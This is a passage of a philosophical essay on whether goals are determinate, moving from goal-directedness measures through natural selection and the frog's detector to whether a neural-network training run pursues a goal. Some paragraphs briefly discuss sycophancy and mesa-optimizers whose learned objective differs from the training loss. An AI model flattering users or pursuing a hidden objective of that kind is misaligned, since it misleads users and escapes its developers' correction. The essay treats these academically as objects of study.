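We might say that she wants any window seat and also dislikes walking. That goal also predicts seat 3 every time and scores 2.08, so her daily behaviour can't distinguish the two goals. We can test them by putting a bag on seat 3. If she moves to the next window seat, "seat 3" was never her goal. But the measure covers only situations that actually occur. MacDermott and colleagues say that their scores can change when the circumstances do, and that considering how a system would behave under interventions might separate true goals from those that happen to fit.

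### The objection from grain

The passenger's case points to a more general difficulty, which is that goal-directedness can depend on how much detail we include when we describe the goal. Hers is 2.08 if we describe her as wanting seat 3, 0.69 if we describe her as wanting a window seat, and 0 if we describe her as wanting any seat, because whichever free seat she chooses would satisfy that goal.

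Rajcic and Søgaard consider describing a goal by a list of propositions. They ask how we could distinguish being directed at that list from being directed at the same list with one more proposition added. The same problem arises if we replace a proposition with a similar one or with one that it implies. If the mouse wants cheese, would it be satisfied with cream cheese, or with legal ownership of the cheese? They think there is in general no way to answer such questions without precise definitions of the goals, which are impractical outside toy examples. They therefore doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, and think a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

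Examining a system's internals may not settle which goal it has. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They take this to show that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. The test was small, and they admit that a different kind of classifier might have done better. They also argue that a goal needn't be wholly inside a system. A mouse that has learned to search for something yellow might still be searching for cheese, because cheese is the yellow thing in its world.

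Behaviour often doesn't settle how specifically to describe a goal, but it may still settle whether the passenger has one. Someone who sits in a random free seat every day scores zero on every description, because no goal predicts his choices better than guessing does. The passenger scores well above zero on two of the three descriptions, and we can see this difference without deciding which description is right. She scores zero on the third, that she wants a seat, only because any free seat would satisfy that goal, so her choice among them doesn't test it.

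A jammed machine that always rolls to seat 3 is a more worrying comparison, because it also scores 2.08. If we accept "seat 3" as a possible goal, the machine seems as goal-directed as the passenger, and if we exclude it, we seem to have decided the question by choosing the grain. We can again test this by putting a bag on the seat. The passenger goes to another window, and the machine runs into the bag. Over many days with different seats taken, "a window seat" would predict the passenger well, but no goal about kinds of seats would predict the machine well. So the choice of grain matters, but much less if we test the system in many situations.

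MacDermott and colleagues limit the problem further by proving that if a system's decisions can affect one thing only through another, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer thing as towards the more distant one. Suppose a mouse can reduce its hunger only by getting the cheese. Then it must be at least as goal-directed towards the cheese as towards being full. We can't use the measure to determine whether the mouse wants cheese for its own sake, which supports Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about which goal it has. But evidence that the mouse is directed towards the distant goal never counts against its being directed towards the nearer one.

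A relative measure can still be objective. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it against the platform or another train, but once we specify which, it isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, a system's score is settled once we fix the outcomes, the class of utility functions and the range of situations. Rajcic and Søgaard would probably accept this, since they describe the scores as revealing a relation between a system and a modelling framework. They also accept that the measures may be useful if researchers make the assumptions behind them explicit.

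Some tests for agency don't require us to identify a particular goal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, on which agents are systems that would adapt their policy if they were aware that their decisions affected the world in a different way. If we reversed the corridor, so that turning left took the mouse to the right, a mouse that learned of the change and reversed its turns would pass. We could establish this without knowing whether it was pursuing the cheese, the water or both. MacDermott and colleagues point out the difficulty that someone applying the test has to label some parts of a causal model as mechanisms, meaning the parts that fix how the other parts behave. The same mouse counts as an agent if the model includes these labels but not if it leaves them out.

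Other researchers name the goal in advance and ask how hard a system is trying to achieve it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method that Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025 for language models. Everitt's team first estimates a model's capabilities in controlled conditions, then works out how well it could do on a larger task with those capabilities, and compares this with its actual performance. The method therefore doesn't count poor performance caused by a missing skill as lack of effort. This separates willingness from ability, but because the method starts from a given task, it can't show what other goals the model might have, or whether there is a fact about what they are.

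Rajcic and Søgaard don't deny that goal-directed behaviour exists. They want researchers to study it by simulating systems that interact with one another, and to look for features such as persistence without first deciding what the goals are. They describe an experiment by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues in which mouse brains seemed to track progress through a task rather than a particular goal. On their reading, animals learn goal-directed behaviour without having a particular goal in mind, which is incompatible with the view that goal-directedness requires a particular goal. Their objection therefore counts against the claim that there is always a fact about which goal a system has, but it doesn't settle whether the system is pursuing one.

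## Whether natural selection has a determinate goal

Biologists and philosophers have argued for much longer about natural selection, another process that nobody takes to have a mind. Veit (2021) points out in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* that popular culture portrays "mother nature" as choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. Darwin's theory doesn't need a chooser. Members of a population differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others, so those variants become more common. Yet biologists say that eyes are for seeing and that a bird's dance is for attracting mates.

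One can ask whether there is a fact about what a particular trait is for, or whether selection as a whole aims at anything. Philosophers have argued more about the first question, and their most common example is the frog.

### What the frog's detector is for

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, describes a simplified version of the case. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of vision and casts an image on its retina. The image's position and speed determine a state of the frog's nervous system that makes it turn its head and shoot out its tongue. The tongue catches the speck, which turns out to be an insect. The frog digests it and is more likely to survive to breed. Frogs today have the detector because this happened often enough to their ancestors.

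We could say that selection favoured the detector for catching small dark moving things, for catching flies, or for catching food. In the ancestors' ponds these mostly went together, so all three descriptions fit the catches that mattered. They come apart in other cases:

| What passes the frog | Does it snap? | If the goal is dark dots | If the goal is flies | If the goal is food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
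| An ordinary fly | Yes | Success | Success | Success |
| An airgun pellet | Yes | Success | Failure | Failure |
| A dark scrap of meat | Yes | Success | Failure | Success |
| A poisonous fly | Yes | Success | Success | Failure |

Since the frog snaps at all four, its behaviour doesn't tell us which column is right.

The answer matters for teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a mental state represents depends on how states of its kind helped the organism's ancestors. If the frog's history doesn't determine what the detector is for, these theories may not determine what the frog represents either. Karen Neander favours the view that it represents a dark dot, because a frog that snaps at a pellet isn't malfunctioning. Ruth Millikan favours something closer to food, because the state exists to guide the tongue, and snapping helps the frog only if there is something worth eating.

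Each line of reasoning is hard to stop. Bergman explains that if we look for whatever triggers the state most directly, we may end up with a pattern of light on the retina. Neander raises the opposite problem for Millikan, using the example of a male hoverfly that chases females. Only some of the females that ancestral males caught were fertile, escaped bats and laid eggs that hatched into fertile young. If the male's state represents everything that success required, he is mistaken whenever he chases a female that a bat will soon eat.

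### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor thought that this kind of problem affected Darwin's theory as a whole. He made the argument in *Against Darwinism* (2008) and developed it with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They accept that living things share common ancestors, but they doubt that natural selection can explain why organisms have the traits they have.

Suppose that some animals in a population have hearts and others don't. The hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, so the animals that pump are exactly the animals that thump. Some generations later, every animal has a heart. There was selection *of* both traits, since both became universal. But most of us would say that there was selection *for* pumping and not for thumping. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reconstructs the argument against saying so as follows:

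1. If there is selection for pumping but not for thumping, then certain counterfactuals are true, such as that pumping would have spread and thumping wouldn't have if the two had come apart.
2. If those counterfactuals are true, then either natural selection has a mind or there are laws about selection-for.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection-for.
5. So it is false that there is selection for pumping but not for thumping.

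A comparison with breeding helps explain the second premise. Animals that farmers breed for better wool may also acquire floppy ears and curly tails. We know the ears were a side effect because we can ask the farmer what she wanted. In the wild there is nobody to ask, so something else has to make it true that one trait was selected for and the other was a side effect. A law could do this if it implied that traits of the first kind spread and traits of the second kind don't.

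Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini defend the fourth premise by pointing out that whether a trait helps an animal depends on what sort of animal it is and where it lives. Sober replies that the gravitational force on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, yet there are still laws of gravity. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that the law of gravity involves only masses and distances, whereas a law of selection would have to cover every kind of creature and environment, and that more than ten thousand species live in Central Park alone.

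Sober takes the argument's conclusion to be that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which one selection favoured. In a reply to critics for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call a view like this preposterous. They say that there is a fact about which trait causes reproductive success, and that scientists can discover it, but that Darwin's theory can't explain how selection distinguishes the two. On their account, selection can respond only to the correlation between a trait and reproductive success, which is the same for two traits that always occur together.

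### Causes without a chooser

Sober accepts the first and third premises and rejects the combination of the other two. By his definition, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. So the difference between pumping and thumping is the ordinary difference between a cause and something that merely accompanies it.

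Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that we can tell apart causes that occur together in cases other than natural selection. If whiskey on the rocks makes you tipsy, you can find out whether the whiskey or the ice did it by having each without the other. Sober says that biologists can do the same with hearts. They could muffle the heart's sound and see whether the animals still thrive, or stop the pumping and leave the sound. If two genes always occur together, researchers can disable one, then the other, then both.

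We need a mind to run the experiment, but there can be something to discover without one, so it is no objection that scientists have minds and selection doesn't. A sieve lets small stones through and holds back large ones. If all the small stones happen to be grey, only grey stones end up underneath, but the sieve has still sorted them by size, since a small red stone would also have fallen through. This is true even if the sieve doesn't represent size or distinguish it from colour.

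Sober also thinks there are laws of the kind the argument denies, or something that serves the same purpose. His example is a special case of Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of the ratio of males to females. Suppose a population has 200 males and 100 females, which mate at random and produce 600 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so the average male has 3 offspring and the average female has 6. If sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, a mother who has only daughters will have about twice as many grandchildren as a mother who has only sons. So there will be selection for producing daughters until the numbers even out.

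This describes what would happen in any such population, although we know it from mathematics, not observation. Sober doesn't mind whether we call it a law. If laws must be empirical, the second premise is false, because a generalization that isn't a law can support the counterfactuals. If they needn't be, the fourth premise is false.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini have a better objection to Sober's definition. Biologists want selection for a trait to explain its success. But if "there was selection for it" just means "it caused success", the explanation is empty, like saying that John is unmarried because he is a bachelor. I think Sober can answer this by specifying what needs explaining, which is why animals have hearts today. They have them because pumping blood caused their ancestors to leave more offspring, who inherited hearts. That claim about earlier generations could have been false,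 and it explains something about later ones.

### What experiments leave open

If this reply works, many apparent indeterminacies disappear. Fodor asked whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. We could test this by putting white and brown bears on dark ground and seeing which catch more seals. If the brown bears do better, matching is what matters, and whiteness helps only on snow.

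Experiments sometimes also reveal a difference between what an animal's behaviour tracks and what makes the behaviour useful. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses plankton that move up and down each day. Experiments with artificial lights show that the plankton are responding to brightness, but they probably benefit by avoiding predators. Okasha is willing to call constant light the goal of the behaviour and avoiding predators its function.

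The frog is a harder case. If we gave frogs flies with no nourishment in them and nourishing pellets that look like flies, they would presumably do well on the pellets and starve on the flies. This would show that flies helped their ancestors only as food. But it wouldn't show that catching dark dots was a mere side effect, like thumping, because the ancestors got their food by catching dark dots and would have gone hungry if we had stopped them.

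Okasha makes the general point with a chain in which a behaviour leads to one result, which leads to another. If the later result improves the animal's chances of reproducing, so does the earlier one, because it causes the later one. Calling one of them "the" function is partly a convention about how to divide up the chain. Sober's method can separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it, but it can't choose between two links of the same chain, because both are causes.

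Some pairs of traits can't occur separately. An animal with an even number of legs has a number of legs divisible by two, and no experiment could produce one trait without the other. It seems best to treat these as a single trait with two descriptions, in which case there is nothing for selection to distinguish.

Other descriptions agree about the past but disagree about the future. In catching insects, the frog's ancestors also caught things that were either insects before the year 2100 or pellets after it. No experiment before 2100 could tell these two descriptions apart, just as none could show that a mouse wants cheese only until then. Bergman thinks teleosemanticists may set such descriptions aside by distinguishing natural from artificial similarities. He doesn't explain the distinction but points out that philosophers need it for many other purposes.

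Manolo Martínez raises a less contrived problem. Suppose a frog's nervous system responds to a speck that moves too fast for any frog to catch. The successes of the frog's ancestors show how the response corresponds to the positions of catchable specks. But many rules agree about all of those specks and disagree about faster ones. Since no frog ever caught a faster one, the ancestors' successes give no reason to prefer one of these rules. An experiment could show how today's frogs respond to faster specks, but not which response would be correct.

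### When there are several answers

Dennett had discussed cases like this two decades before Fodor's article. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he imagines a drinks machine that accepts American quarters and is moved to Panama, where it also accepts a local coin. Accepting the Panamanian coin would be an error in the United States but not in Panama, where people chose the machine because it accepts that coin. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and only how people use it determines what its "coin accepted" state means.

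Dennett thinks the same is true of the frog, and of us. Natural selection gives us grounds for preferring some interpretations to others, but when those grounds don't settle the matter, no deeper fact does. He and Fodor agree that selection has no intentions. Fodor sees this as a serious problem for the theory, while Dennett sees it as a reason to stop looking for a further answer. Dennett's view seems right about the links of a single chain. It would be wrong to say there is no answer about pumping and thumping, but his view doesn't imply that, because selection gives us grounds to choose between them.

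Bergman argues that the frog represents something even if Dennett is right. He says we expect the content of a mental state to give a standard for mistakes, make sense of behaviour, and specify what the state indicates about the world. Several contents together can do all of these. If the frog snaps at a pellet, its state is correct in that there is a speck and incorrect in that there is no insect. The state is a better sign of specks than of insects, but the snap makes more sense if there is an insect. The two contents can both be true, so a description that includes both is more informative than either alone.

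Bergman exempts human beliefs because of the many inferences they take part in. To illustrate, he imagines a frog that, after swallowing a few pellets, learns to stop reacting to specks that follow the pop of an airgun. If its state were about specks, we would have to say that it now misses specks it used to detect, even though it has become better at feeding itself. It makes more sense to say that the state was about food all along. Human beliefs are more flexible still, and Bergman thinks the constant across all their uses is that acting on them tends to succeed when they are true.

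This is plausible, but he admits it isn't conclusive. One challenge, again from Martínez, concerns beliefs that nobody could act on, such as the belief that there was food inside a volcano while it was erupting. Nobody's ancestors benefited from such a belief, yet its meaning seems clear. Bergman says he is optimistic about meeting the challenge but leaves the defence for another occasion.

He first supported his view by comparing the frog's state with a vague word, but he now thinks the two are probably different. If "tall" is vague, then for any exact height near the borderline, it is unsettled whether that height is the cutoff. The frog's state, by contrast, definitely meets both the conditions for representing a speck and the conditions for representing an insect.

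The book-writer had three admissible versions of her goal, and it wasn't settled that any of them was hers. But if Bergman's later view is right and applies to goals, the frog's detector has no single goal because it has several, and it is settled that it has each one. Leaving aside the blurred edges of words like "food", these are determinate objectives, so the detector satisfies premise 1 of the three-line argument even on the strong reading.

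### When organisms have goals

Okasha asks when biologists are justified in attributing goals to whole organisms, as they often do. A biologist might say that a female rat kills her malformed pups because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. The biologist may be explaining why the behaviour evolved, treating its function as a goal, without claiming that the rat has these thoughts.

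Okasha thinks that talk of goals adds something to talk of functions, because a goal belongs to the whole animal, whereas a function belongs to a single trait. Attributing a goal to an animal therefore assumes what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its reproductive success (fitness). Where this is roughly true, treating the animal as an agent captures a real fact about it, even if it has no thoughts.

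An organism's traits and behavior don't always help it to reproduce. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that disrupt the production of sperm with a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer viable sperm, which is bad for the fly but good for the X chromosome. Most of the fly's traits help it to reproduce and this one doesn't, so a biologist who asks what the fly is trying to achieve by it will be confused. Similarly, an ant that carries a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip. A sheep may then eat the ant, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle.

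It is unclear how much unity an animal needs to count as an agent. Wilson, in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's 2018 book of the same name, points out that if a single trait with a different origin were enough to destroy unity, probably no organism would be unified. Okasha doesn't require perfect unity, but then it is less clear when we should stop treating the fly as the agent and treat its genes as agents instead. Wilson adds that people have a good deal of internal conflict and we still understand them as agents. This seems a fair criticism of unity as a strict test, but unity as a matter of degree still explains why the ant's climb is a poor example of an ant pursuing its goals.

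### Whether selection itself aims at anything

An organism can have goals even if the process that produced it has none. Okasha thinks that treating the products of selection as agents is often justified, but that treating selection itself as an agent often leads to confusion.

The obvious candidate for selection's goal is fitness. According to Wilson, Okasha concludes that there is no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness, because the models that yield this result rely on assumptions that don't always hold. For example, suppose that a fraction *p* of a population of animals shares food. Every animal has 2 offspring plus 3*p* more because of the shared food, but sharers have 1 fewer. Sharers then have 1 + 3*p* offspring and the others have 2 + 3*p*, so sharing dies out. As it does, the population's average fitness, 2 + 2*p*, falls from 4 when every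 animal shares to 2 when none does.

The reproductive success of each organism doesn't fit every case as the goal of selection, because the fruit fly's X chromosome spreads at the expense of the fly. The spread of whichever genes are best at spreading does fit every case, but only because this goal comes close to a description of what selection is. If a gene spreads at the expense of its rivals because of its effects, there was selection for it, whatever those effects were. Selection can't fail to achieve this goal, any more than the bottle cap can fail to do whatever it does.

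Selection can still tend toward a definite outcome in particular cases. In Fisher's population, selection favours offspring of whichever sex is rarer, so the population tends to return to equal numbers of males and females, and will do so again if a disease kills half the males. By Flint's conditions, equal numbers are an exact target. They needn't be good for the population, which could often grow faster with more females, since one male can father many young. Selection doesn't produce equal numbers everywhere, because the result depends on random mating and on sons and daughters taking the same resources to rear. If we call equal numbers a goal, it is the goal of this population under these conditions, and other populations will have other goals.

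## Whether a training process pursues a goal

Natural selection seems to have no general goal, although a particular population under particular conditions can tend toward a definite outcome. Training may be similar. Gradient descent is a method for lowering any number you give it, but the engineers who trained the mouse gave it a particular one. So whether a training process pursues a goal may depend on which of at least three things we mean by "a training process".

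### The rule, the run and the pipeline

The smallest part of a training process that might pursue a goal is the update rule, which subtracts the step size times the slope of the loss from each parameter. The rule works equally well on a loss for finding cheese and a loss for avoiding it, so it would be odd to say that the rule itself pursues a goal, or that long division pursues a particular answer.

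The next candidate is the rule together with a loss, some data and a starting point, which I will call a run. People usually mean a run when they say that training aims at something.

The largest system in training that might pursue a goal is the whole pipeline, including the engineers. Suppose they always put the cheese in the top right corner, and the mouse learns to run to that corner whether or not there is cheese in it. The loss doesn't reveal the mistake, because the cheese is always there during the run. But the engineers notice, move the cheese around and train again, so the pipeline corrects a mistake that the run could not.

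Some pipelines now hand part of the engineers' job to AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), such systems search for ways to train a known fault out of a model, and each method they propose consists of a training objective and a training set. One case study concerned sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, in a small language model. Systems that had to keep a standard loss and could vary only the data did not match the unrestricted search. In another restricted search, the systems could also use a loss that compares the model's output probabilities with a teacher's, and 127 of the 151 methods that passed a check on the model's capabilities used it, including the best one. In a pipeline like this, the loss is a means of fixing the fault, and someone can replace it with a loss that works better.

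The trained network is a product of the training process, so whether the network has a goal is a separate question. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimizer, and the network a mesa-optimizer if it runs its own search. The network's objective can differ from the loss, because the two need only agree on the training data. The network may therefore have a goal even if the training run has none, just as an organism can have goals even if natural selection has none.

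### One base objective or several targets

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "base objective" for whatever criterion the base optimizer uses to select between possible systems. In reinforcement learning, this is usually the expected total reward. Their definition assumes a single criterion, as descriptions of training usually still do. For example, the textbook-style *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes training as tuning the parameters to minimize the cost function, another name for the loss.

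Hubinger and colleagues recognize that the loss may not be what the programmers want, and they treat this as a gap between the training run's objective and the programmers'. That seems a good answer for a training run, but it doesn't help with the pipeline, since the programmers are part of it.

What the programmers want is also much less exact than the loss. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, considers a hypothetical future AI system and distinguishes what its developers intend, what they write down, and what the training process rewards. A written specification that requires the system always to be honest might not settle whether it may tell white lies or phrase true statements to mislead. The people and AI models that score the system's behaviour may also misjudge whether it was honest. Kokotajlo expects even a thousand-page specification to leave gaps, as legal codes do, and notes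 that judges sometimes conclude that several readings of a law are equally correct. Appealing to intentions doesn't close the gaps, because a large project has hundreds of employees and it is unclear whose intentions count. He thinks what gets rewarded is more precisely defined than the specification, and the specification more precisely than the intentions. So the target becomes less determinate as we include more of the pipeline.

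The target can also change during training. Engineers add new data and tasks, and in reinforcement learning the mouse's own routes determine which situations it learns from next. But a run that reduces one loss for a week and a different one the next week may have had two determinate targets, one after the other, like the law student.

Developers may also train a system on several requirements at once. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a loss, and imitation can mislead because hazards are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one situation in 10,000 is a hazard:

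| | Loss on ordinary roads | Loss in hazards | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.1000 |
| Model B | 0.101 | 0.01 | 0.1010 |

Model A has the lower average, although it does terribly in hazards. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that practitioners avoid this problem by designing a family of requirements by hand, such as stopping fully at stop signs. They propose giving each requirement its own loss, data and acceptable threshold. If the thresholds are 0.15 on ordinary roads and 0.05 in hazards, B meets both requirements and A fails the one for hazards. Doing better on a requirement that the car already meets brings no further benefit, so each requirement works like a target set.

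Replacing the single loss with several requirements makes the target indeterminate only if nothing determines how to combine them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua combine them into one number, the probability that the system violates a requirement drawn at random, and a run that minimised this number would have a determinate objective. Indeterminacy is more likely in the pipeline, where one engineer may care more about a smooth ride and another about stop signs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open how to choose requirements that faithfully capture what people want.

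Another recent challenge to the usual picture is that training doesn't reach the minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its stated objective, because networks can't represent every function, data are imperfect and computing power is limited. This is true, but it is a weak objection to treating the base objective as a goal, since a mouse that never finds the cheese can still be looking for it. A better objection is that a training run may favour some solutions over others with exactly the same loss.

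### Two parameters and a line

Suppose that a model has two parameters, *w*1 and *w*2, and that the loss is (*w*1 + *w*2 − 1)². The loss is zero whenever the two parameters add up to 1, so every point on the line *w*1 + *w*2 = 1 is a perfect solution. The slope is the same for both parameters, 2(*w*1 + *w*2 − 1). With a step size of 0.1, two runs go as follows:

| Step | Run from (0, 0) | Run from (1, −1) | Loss in both runs |
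|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.2) | (1.2, −0.8) | 0.36 |
| 2 | (0.32, 0.32) | (1.32, −0.68) | 0.13 |
| Limit | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0 |

Because both parameters always move by the same amount, the difference between them never changes. Each run therefore goes straight to the point on the line nearest to where it started.

The first run could be described as aiming for the point (0.5, 0.5), for the line, or for the nearest point on the line. The second run ends somewhere else, but someone might say that each run has its own point as its goal. We can test this by moving the parameters after the first run has settled at (0.5, 0.5). If we push them to (1.1, 0.5), they add up to 1.6, so the run moves back to the line, but it arrives at (0.8, 0.2) and stays there. If (0.5, 0.5) had been its goal, it should have gone back to that point. If we instead push the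 parameters along the line to (0.9, 0.1), the run doesn't move at all.

This rules out the single-point goal and leaves the other two, as long as "nearest" means nearest to wherever the last push left the run. Another test is to block the run's path. Suppose we start again from (1, −1) and hold *w*2 fixed. The run can't go straight to the line, so it raises *w*1 alone and reaches the line at (2, −1), much as a mouse finds another way when we block its corridor. But it has missed the nearest point, and if we release *w*2 it doesn't move there. Someone who favours the nearest-point description can reply that (2, −1) was the nearest point the run could reach. The passenger who takes the nearest window seat raised the same difficulty, because everything she did also fitted wanting any window seat and disliking the walk.

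If *w*1 has twice the step size of *w*2 and the run starts from (0, 0), it ends at about (0.67, 0.33), which is on the line but isn't the nearest point. This suggests that the loss makes the run go to the line, while the update rule determines where on the line it ends. If we count the rule as part of the process, the nearest-point description has some support. If we want a description that still holds when engineers swap one rule for another, only the line fits.

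### What the update rule favours

Larger networks have many solutions with equal loss too, and researchers have studied which ones training reaches. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained networks to copy their input. In the simplest case, the network multiplies its input by a number *a* and then by a number *b*, so it copies perfectly whenever *ab* = 1. Random errors in the training answers add 1 to the average loss whatever the network does, so the average loss is (*ab* − 1)² + 1, which is lowest everywhere on the curve *ab* = 1.

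If the network followed the slope of the average loss smoothly, it would stop wherever it met the curve. Arditi and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which moves in discrete steps and estimates the slope from a few random examples at a time. Their runs reached the curve quickly, then drifted slowly along it and ended near (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where they started.

The drift comes from the random errors. Even on the curve, each example pushes the parameters a little, and the pushes are stronger when *a* and *b* are unequal. The average squared push is 4(*a*² + *b*²). Arditi and colleagues explain the drift using what they call the entropic loss, which is the ordinary loss plus a term proportional to this average. With their step size of 0.01 and one example at a time, the extra term is 0.02 at (1, 1) and 0.0425 at (2, 0.5). The ordinary loss is 1 at both points, so only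 the extra term distinguishes them.

*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which introduced this use of the entropic loss, argues that the written loss doesn't fully explain how stochastic gradient descent behaves. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) finds that the method favors some solutions over others that are equally good, and that this bias disappears if every step uses all the data.

One could conclude that the entropic loss is the real goal of these runs. Researchers can work it out in advance and use it to make predictions that could prove wrong, so it isn't an empty description like the bottle cap's objective. For example, in larger versions of the copying network, it predicts that if the errors in one coordinate have 16 times the variance of those in another, the first layer will stretch that coordinate twice as much. The trained networks closely matched predictions of this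 kind.

But the entropic loss depends on choices that seem to have little to do with a goal. Halving the step size halves the extra term. Writing each of the network's weight matrices as a product of two matrices changes which solution is favoured, even though the network can still compute the same functions. The formula is also an approximation that leaves out smaller effects. In the larger networks it still doesn't pick out a single solution, because it allows any rotation of the network's internal representation.

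So a run can have two precise objectives, each of which could be considered its own. The written loss is in the program, while the entropic loss better predicts where the parameters end up. If no fact favours either objective, this is the kind of non-uniqueness that premise 2 of the three-line argument requires. Hubinger and colleagues could reasonably answer that the program's explicit representation of the written loss is a fact that favours it. But this answer relies on their definition of an optimizer, so someone who identifies goals by behaviour has no reason to accept it.

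### Four accounts of training

On the precise-objective view, a training run has a goal if the written loss counts as the run's own objective. The loss determines how good each parameter setting is, and the program uses it at each step. Hubinger and colleagues accept this. The view excludes the run only if we also require the objective to predict where the run ends up.

The forum post *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* proposes a different precise objective. Gradient descent stops wherever the slope is zero, whether at the top of a hill or the bottom of a valley. The post therefore suggests that gradient descent's "true objective" is a zero slope, and that the loss is the objective of the human designer, who delegates to gradient descent. The square-root program is a counterexample. Its slope is zero at a guess of 0, but if you start it at 0.1 it moves away from 0 toward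 1.414, and at first its slope gets steeper, from about 0.8 at 0.1 to 3.5 at 0.5. A process trying to flatten the slope would have moved toward 0. In the comments, the post's author conceded that the stated objective had the wrong form and wasn't unique.

On Tenenbaum's account of vague projects, a training run pursues nothing, because his theory applies only to beings that act intentionally. A run has only two of the things that keep a human pursuit on course, which are self-correction and a crude response to failure, in that a bad result usually produces a bigger step. It has no plan and doesn't understand what it is doing. The engineers are a clear example of people with a vague project. They want a good enough mouse, they can't say exactly how good, and no single day of training is necessary. It is harder to say whether the project belongs to the pipeline as a whole when its members want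 different things.

A run fits the target-set view well. The line in the two-parameter example meets Flint's conditions if the step size is below 0.5, since the run then reaches it from everywhere and returns to it after a push. Above 0.5, each step overshoots by more than the last, like the torpedo that swings further from its ship. The nearest point isn't a target set, because it changes with every push. The copying network is less clear, because the whole curve and the pair of points near which the runs ended both qualify. The run reaches the curve early and one of the points later, and nothing about the run determines how long we should watch.

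From the intentional stance, "it will get the loss down" is a useful prediction. Anyone can make it without knowing the values of a million parameters, and it usually stays true if the engineers change the starting point, the step size or even the update rule. But in the two-parameter example the update rule predicts every step exactly and is just as short, so Orseau and colleagues' comparison would favour calling the run a device. Finding some goal that fits the run also shows little, since any deterministic behaviour is best for some goal. Maximum entropy goal-directedness would tend to favour the narrower of two goals that fit, as it did with the passenger's seat, but this is no evidence that the narrower goal is the run's own.

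| Account | Does the run pursue a goal? | Main reason | Does the pipeline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise objective | Yes, if the written loss is its own | The program represents the loss and uses it at every step | Only if its members' aims amount to one ranking |
| Vague project | No | It does nothing intentionally | Yes, at least through the engineers |
| Target set | Yes | It reaches low loss from many starts and recovers from pushes | Yes, if it reliably recovers from bad runs |
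| Intentional stance | Yes, but weakly | The goal predicts the result, but a short rule may predict more | Yes, since no short rule predicts what engineers will try next |

Only the vague-project account implies outright that the run has no goal, and its reason is unrelated to determinacy, since the account was designed for people whose ends are indeterminate. On two of the accounts, the pipeline has a better claim than the run to be pursuing something, even though its target is less determinate. If training lacks something that agents have, the missing thing is probably not a precise objective.

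### What else training may lack

A training run may lack a choice among means. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that having a function is not enough for having a goal. The heart has a function, which it can perform well or badly, but it isn't an agent. He thinks the same of AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of something later.

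Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. On his view, an agent produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs because of a process that includes learning. That process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and has the function of promoting some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode. A system that learns Atari games by reinforcement meets these conditions because credit for a high score passes back to the earlier moves that made it possible. Butlin adds that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment may even act for reasons.

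This is a claim about the mouse. For the run, the outputs are changes to the parameters and the inputs are slopes. Each change affects the next slope, but gradient descent doesn't exploit this. Suppose that a run is in a valley whose lowest loss is 0.3, and that beyond a ridge at 0.5 there is another valley where the loss is 0. Every small step toward the ridge raises the loss, so the run settles at 0.3. A traveller would accept a few steps uphill to reach the better valley. Random variation might carry the run over the ridge, but only by luck. The run also hasn't learned to respond to slopes as it does, since the engineers fixed the rule.

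This is a difference between gradient descent and a mouse, but not every training process has to share it. Hubinger and colleagues mention systems that tune gradient descent. Suppose engineers use a second network to choose the updates and reward it only for a low loss at the end of the run. It might learn to cross ridges, and it would then seem to meet Butlin's conditions. Yet its target would be no more determinate than that of gradient descent, because all the points on the line *w*1 + *w*2 = 1 would still have the same loss.

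A run may also lack a model of its situation. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to form counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions as essential to agency. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, hold that agency requires action grounded in beliefs and desires, and coherent behaviour that follows from a model of the world. The run that trains the mouse has no representation of mazes or cheese. It receives numbers and would process them the same way if they came from a spam filter.

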